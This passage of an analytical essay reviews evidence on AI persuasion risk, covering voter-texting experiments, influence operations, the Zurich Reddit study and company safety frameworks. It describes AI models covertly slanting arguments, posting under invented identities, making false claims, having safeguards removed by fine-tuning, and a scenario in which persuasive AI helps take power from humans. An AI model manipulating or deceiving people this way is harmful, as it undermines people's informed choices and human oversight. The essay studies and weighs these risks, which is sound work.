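Election totals are also too crude to detect these effects. Suppose a campaign held AI conversations with 100,000 of a state's three million voters and raised its support among them by five percentage points. It would gain 5,000 supporters. Even if all of them had switched sides, the margin would move by only a third of a point, far less than the four-point polling error. The final polls would already include anyone persuaded before they were taken, so that part of the change wouldn't show up as a gap between the polls and the result.

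Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more relevant. OpenAI's first report described five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation's material spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This fits Musser's view that writing was never the propagandists' main difficulty.

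But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. One that ran on an open model would not appear in the company's records, and successful covert work is presumably harder to spot than accounts talking to themselves. That first report also dates from 2024, when models were weaker. The essay's other example is hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind but cites no measurement either way.

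The argument against the sceptics that successful operations stay hidden is weak if pushed too far, because no evidence could then count against it. An operation that had moved millions of people would probably have left some sign in polls or in what people were saying, so Tadepalli's examples are good evidence against mass persuasion on that scale. They can't rule out a few thousand changed votes, and the essay deliberately covers only politics and social media. Every insider in the recent scam interviews reported using AI daily, so AI-assisted persuasion isn't hard to find outside politics.

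### The experiment on Reddit

Another experiment also challenges Tadepalli's claim. University of Zurich researchers had GPT-4o post under various accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, without the users' knowledge or consent. Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. When OpenAI asked contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o had written in the style of the forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

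The study had serious ethical faults. Nobody on the forum had consented to it, and the model's persuasive comments used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash.

The design has faults too. Real users choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in, so they aren't equivalent to a randomised control group. Someone who says on a forum that their mind has changed may not hold the new view a month later. Readers may also have deferred to what they took to be painful personal experience, in which case the result reflects the power of a convincing lie more than the quality of the model's arguments. Chen and colleagues found no gain when their chatbot posed as a teacher, but a teacher's opinion on tuition draws much less sympathy than a painful personal experience.

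Linch thinks the study's lack of ethics makes it more realistic, because people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow research rules. That seems fair, and it counters the objection that AI persuades only people who know they are in an experiment. But Tadepalli's point about willing listeners still applies, since everyone who posts on the forum has asked to hear the other side.

### The case for greater worry

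Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, accepts much of the sceptics' evidence about the present. Linch rates mid-2026 AI as more persuasive than professionals but less persuasive than the best humans in laboratory settings, and as less persuasive than professionals outside the lab. One reason for the lower rating outside the lab is that people in jobs built on persuasion have adopted AI about as fast as other office workers, and much more slowly than software engineers.

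Linch expects that AI could soon become meaningfully more persuasive than the most persuasive humans. Outdoing Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy would be enough to cause concern, even without anything like hypnosis. Linch thinks many of the earliest and most likely ways AI could take power from humans depend on such an ability. It could also do harm without a takeover, by spreading false beliefs just when people need to make good decisions about AI, or by locking in preferences that people would have rejected after more thought.

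One of Linch's examples is making a general believe that all the other generals support a coup. Someone who wanted that outcome could afford thousands of hours of conversation for a slim chance of success, so the break-even rule applies as it does to fraud, but with a larger budget and payoff. Small average effects on survey participants are therefore little reassurance about such cases.

However, the rule assumes that the persuader can keep trying. A scammer can fail with 199 people and profit from the next, because most of the 199 never hear of one another. Generals are few, and one who reports a suspicious conversation can put all the others on guard. The chance of success on each attempt therefore matters a great deal for such targets, and nobody has measured it.

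After recent reports of AI speeding up AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI research is fully automated. Linch also leans towards seeing a pause in AI development as the higher priority.

### Who gains if persuasion becomes cheap

Hackenburg and colleagues say one remaining question is "on whose behalf" people will use AI's persuasive ability, a line highlighted by the newsletter Import AI (2026). Cheap conversation helps small groups most relative to their resources. With $5,000, a residents' association could buy about 1,360 conversations at the Meta price and gain 68 supporters for a policy, if it could find enough people willing to talk. The same money spent on professional canvassers' wages would gain about six.

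A rival with $5 million could still buy a thousand times as many conversations. It would saturate its audience sooner, so its lead in supporters should be smaller than its lead in money, but it would remain far ahead. Cheap dialogue lets poorer groups take part but doesn't make them equal to richer ones, except in places so small that the richer group runs out of people to reach.

Persuasion can benefit both sides. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them true evidence that it does. Very capable AI could find many more such opportunities. On this view, a persuader is like a market maker, who earns a margin by arranging trades that both sides want. This describes an honest saleswoman or a good charity appeal fairly well. But it doesn't settle how the two sides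 split the benefit, and a persuader who knows much more than the customer can keep most of it.

The companies that supply the models already have an audience, and they decide what others may do with their systems. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while it remained about as good at debunking. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

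A company could use the same kind of control to favour its own interests, for example by letting its model argue against a new tax on AI but not for one. Users who noticed would probably discount what it said, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a warning about bias made a chatbot less persuasive. The company's rules also apply only to its own models, and criminals and governments can run open ones. Additional training can also remove the safeguards from a company's model, as researchers showed with GPT-4o.

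## What should an assessment of persuasion risk measure?

AI companies use tests run before release to help decide what their models will argue for. A test that measures the wrong thing can make a model look much safer or much more dangerous than it is.

### What common tests leave out

People's ratings of how persuasive an argument seems can be a poor guide to whether it changed their minds, though asking for them is the quickest test. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for a theory and 3.84 when it argued against one. They also said they heard more new information when it argued for the theory. Yet beliefs moved by about the same amount in both cases.

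Ratings still have some value. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* compared 15 combinations of models and instructions, and the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.87), but not significantly with whether they signed a petition.

Another quick test is whether a model will try to persuade people when asked. In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, models from four companies did so in every conversation, although some were more persuasive than others. Google DeepMind (2026) therefore measures propensity (how often a model tries to manipulate people) separately from efficacy (whether it succeeds). It randomly assigns people to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison group without AI.

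Single-message tests can't show how a model handles an objection. Survey experiments with real conversations can, but every participant has the conversation, so these experiments don't measure how many people would encounter the persuasion outside the study. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 40% of the people with the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income.

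### Eight quantities to measure

| Quantity | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | Spending and conversation counts from real recruitment, separately for each channel |
| Share who converse | A count of everyone contacted, and a fixed rule for what counts as a conversation |
| Effect against the best existing alternative | Random assignment to the AI, to whatever the persuader would otherwise use, or to a control group |
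| Durability | The same question, scored the same way, when people have to decide |
| Behaviour | A recorded action such as a signature, payment or vote |
| Accuracy | A fact-check of each claim, and a judgement of whether the whole argument misleads |
| Detectability | Tests of whether users and outside auditors notice the AI and its aim |
| Who controls access | Refusal rates for each model and position, and the performance of open models |

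The best existing alternative to an AI model depends on the persuader. A campaign might otherwise buy adverts, a charity might hire canvassers, and a scam compound already has forced labour. A model that adds little for one could add a lot for another, so a single persuasion score can't cover all three.

### Attitudes and actions

The study of political actions involved 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants talked to a model for about seven minutes. To sign a petition, they then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

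The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to give people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The gain was 23.7 points for a combined strategy that let the model choose among all the techniques. All eight strategies worked, and the differences between them were fairly small.

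The evidence that effects on attitudes and actions are uncorrelated is limited by the small number of conditions compared. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The range is wider in the second experiment, which compared only eight strategies.

Attitudes moved mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas signatures came mainly from people who did. This is better evidence for treating attitudes and actions separately. A model can produce a lot of political action while changing few minds, and a test of attitudes alone would miss it. However, signing a petition takes very little effort and the participants were paid, so the result is weaker evidence about voting or giving up a large sum of money.

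Actions can also change less than beliefs. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory and say how likely they would be to post it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When models argued for the theory, that proportion rose by at most nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they tell a researcher they believe.

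### True claims, false claims and misleading ones

An assessment has to check accuracy directly, because the audience's reactions won't reveal it. In the 2026 expert study by Hackenburg and colleagues, false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and whether people felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of a persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). But the study didn't randomly assign accuracy, so it can't show what would happen if a persuader had to stop making false claims.

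Costello and colleagues came closer to testing that when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The share of its claims for conspiracy theories that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. By those figures, weaker arguments account for about four of the seven points lost, and the model's failure to argue for the theory accounts for the other three.

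The remaining effect is harder to prevent, because a model can mislead people with true statements by leaving out context or placing suggestive facts side by side. Without the truthfulness instruction, even the most accurate quarter of GPT-4o's conversations raised belief by 11.5 points. Checking claims one at a time would miss much of this effect.

The newer models had explicit permission to invent evidence, but making more false claims didn't seem to make them more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, with 41% of its claims false. Grok 4 raised it by 20.9 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89% false. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a model can make fewer false claims than others and still be more persuasive.

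### A campaign that texts voters

The table covers a hypothetical campaign that sends a million texts about a policy and has an AI answer the replies. It uses the reply rate from the Wisconsin court election, Vector Political's figure for how many people keep texting, and the lasting effect from the tuition experiment.

| Quantity | Best available entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition cost | $17–$33 per long exchange | Guessed, from an assumed three cents per text |
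| Share who converse | 0.9% reply, and 10–20% of those stay for ten texts | Reply rate counted in one campaign; the rest is a vendor's figure |
| Effect against the best alternative | Five points against no persuasion | Measured in a survey; nobody has compared AI texting with ordinary texts |
| Durability | The five points lasted five weeks | Measured in the same survey, on one policy |
| Behaviour | No figure for votes | Unknown |
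| Accuracy | No figure for false claims | Unknown |
| Detectability | The Wisconsin texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant | Known for one campaign; nobody tested whether voters noticed its aim |
| Who controls access | The texting vendor, the model's supplier and the mobile carriers | Known in outline |

The estimate is the product of these figures, so their uncertainties compound. With a 0.9% reply rate, 10% of repliers staying and an effect of 1.8 points, which is what might remain after several months, the campaign persuades 16 people. With Vector's highest reply rate of 10%, 20% of repliers staying and the immediate effect of 13 points, it persuades 2,600. The reply rate alone accounts for an elevenfold difference. It is the easiest of these figures to measure, since texting platforms already count replies, but an AI company can't learn it from testing the model.

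The effect on voters is harder to measure. The obvious experiment would text a random half of the voter list and then survey everyone, but hardly anyone who receives a text has a conversation. If 15% of repliers stay, the average effect across everyone texted is 0.007 percentage points. A standard calculation of the sample size needed is

*people per group = 16 × 0.25 ÷ effect²*

This gives almost 900 million people in each group, more than twice the population of the United States.

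A practical alternative is to randomise people who are already talking. The AI would chat neutrally for the first few texts, and software would then randomly assign it to argue for the policy or discuss something else. Detecting a five-point effect would take about 1,600 people in each group, which means sending roughly two to four million texts. At three cents each, these would cost $53,000 to $107,000, before allowing for people who ignore the final survey. A large vendor could afford this, and the result would be far more informative than another reply rate.

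### What companies and governments now assess

The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The second version (2025) tracks three areas, which don't include persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI will handle persuasion through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

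The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion is no longer even a research category, the lower tier for risks that OpenAI studies but doesn't formally track. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from the framework is defensible if the framework is only for severe harm, since the measured effects on elections are small. But usage rules don't measure whether a model has become more dangerous. If persuasion were a tracked category, a test result could trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities in a coming model. It is unclear whether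 OpenAI has returned persuasion to the framework since 2025.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" enough that additional severe harm could reasonably be expected, compared with a world without generative AI.

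This definition covers actions as well as beliefs. But whether harm reaches a severe scale also depends on how many people the model talks to and who they are, which the company can only guess before release.

Another, more troublesome clause lets Google DeepMind consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Small models can be made nearly as persuasive as much larger ones, and University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) stresses that such models are widely available. By the clause's reasoning, almost any new model would add little risk. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

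The safety chapter of Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) requires companies to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code binds only companies that sign it. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* lists 29 signatories, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and says full enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign any of the code. OpenAI therefore has to assess harmful manipulation for Europe, although it dropped that risk from its own framework in 2025.

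European officials seem to recognise the limits of testing before release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at a meeting on 17 July, the Commission's AI Office discussed complementing those tests with information on how people use models. For persuasion, that could include how often and for how long people talk to models about politics.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that lists human influence among its main research areas, has probably done more than anyone to measure the effect of a conversation once it begins. Gausen says in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that the team has studied nearly 100,000 people interacting with AI systems. But the institute's experiments, like most others, use recruited participants, so they can't measure exposure.

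### Refusals and truthfulness

Some safeguards limit which claims and positions a model will argue for. When told to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 did so in 21% of conversations, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 did so in 88% to 97%. People's belief in the theories fell by 14 points after they talked to GPT-5.2, even though it was told to raise it. A company can therefore build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but a persuader can switch to one of the three rival models that will.

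Refusals are less suitable for ordinary politics. The models in the August 2025 experiment never declined to argue about tuition or the minimum wage, and it's hard to see why they should, since campaigners argue about these issues every day. An instruction to be truthful is easier to justify, but a campaign that writes its own instructions can leave it out. The supplier would have to train the model to be truthful, and the model could still mislead people with true facts.

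### Disclosure

Disclosure makes AI persuasion easier to detect but doesn't seem to make it much weaker. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, in earlier research, labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The stronger argument for disclosure is that people have a right to know what they are talking to.

A disclosure rule also works only if models follow it. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in text and speech across five languages. It does not check whether they disclose their purpose, and a chatbot can truthfully say it is an AI without revealing who is paying for the opinions it expresses.

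### Contact and identity rules

Rules about contacting people raise the acquisition cost, which accounts for nearly all the spending. If registration and consent requirements doubled the price of a text from three cents to six, the cost per persuaded person would roughly double. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect identity checks on messaging and social platforms to limit how many people a persuasive AI can reach.

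The objection to raising contact costs is that it hurts a residents' association more than a national party. Criminals will ignore consent rules, so only checks that block their accounts will slow them down. None of these measures affects a company whose users come to its chatbot on their own.

### Outside audits

Outside audits are needed mainly because that company controls both the model and the instructions. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. In 100 similar conversations, an auditor would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. But the auditor wouldn't know which subject to look for, and a single mention wouldn't prove anything.

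Averages could also mislead an auditor. The researchers' chatbot argued for basic income with some people and against it with others, so pooling the conversations could cancel out much of the slant. An auditor who could read the hidden instructions wouldn't have to infer them, although slant from training would still be hard to find. None of the experiments described here tested how well audits catch covert persuasion.

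### Warning users

Training is meant to make users less likely to accept a model's arguments, and a short warning may help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. A model then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the participant's initial view. The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Adding which side the model would take made no further detectable difference.

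If the figure holds outside a survey, the warning nearly doubles the cost of persuading one person, from $74 to about $142. General trust in AI hardly fell, so people didn't become suspicious of everything a chatbot told them.

I would treat "half" as a rough figure.

 

Warnings reduced movement by an average of 2.1 points, while people without a warning moved by about 8.4 points. That suggests a reduction closer to a quarter, although the two averages weight the topics differently. However, the effect of a warning on real persuasion may be larger than it looks. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even if nobody argues with them, and a warning can't prevent that drift. The experiments had no group that nobody tried to persuade, so we can't tell how much of the movement this explains.

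Participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the experiments didn't test whether it works weeks later or after people have seen it many times. The warning could also weaken useful persuasion, such as a conversation that corrects a vaccine myth, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether it does. Earlier work on conspiracy theories is mildly reassuring on this point, because telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably reduce the AI's effect.

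### Signs to watch for

In politics, the most useful sign to watch is the price of starting a conversation. If adverts keep 14% of their survey effect, they cost about $7 per persuaded person. A chatbot with a five-point lasting effect would match that if a whole conversation cost about 36 cents, which is between a tenth and a seventh of what Chen and colleagues paid in 2025. A fall to that level would be a reason to worry even if models were no more persuasive than before.

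Independent counts showing that 5–10% of people answer AI texts would also raise concern, especially if many of them kept talking. Concern would also rise if campaigns ran their own randomised tests and then bought more AI conversations. A single purchase is weaker evidence, because the campaign may only be following a trend.

An assessment of fraud should focus more on who the victims are than on reply rates or survey effects. A rise in long romance scams that take only a few thousand dollars from each victim would suggest that models had replaced much of the labour. An assessment of chatbot companies should check whether a model's arguments about policies that affect its maker, such as a tax on AI, differ from its arguments about similar policies that don't.

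Concern should fall if reply rates drop as AI texts become common, or if warnings still work months later. A well-run experiment that randomised voters during real text exchanges and found almost no effect would be more reassuring than either.
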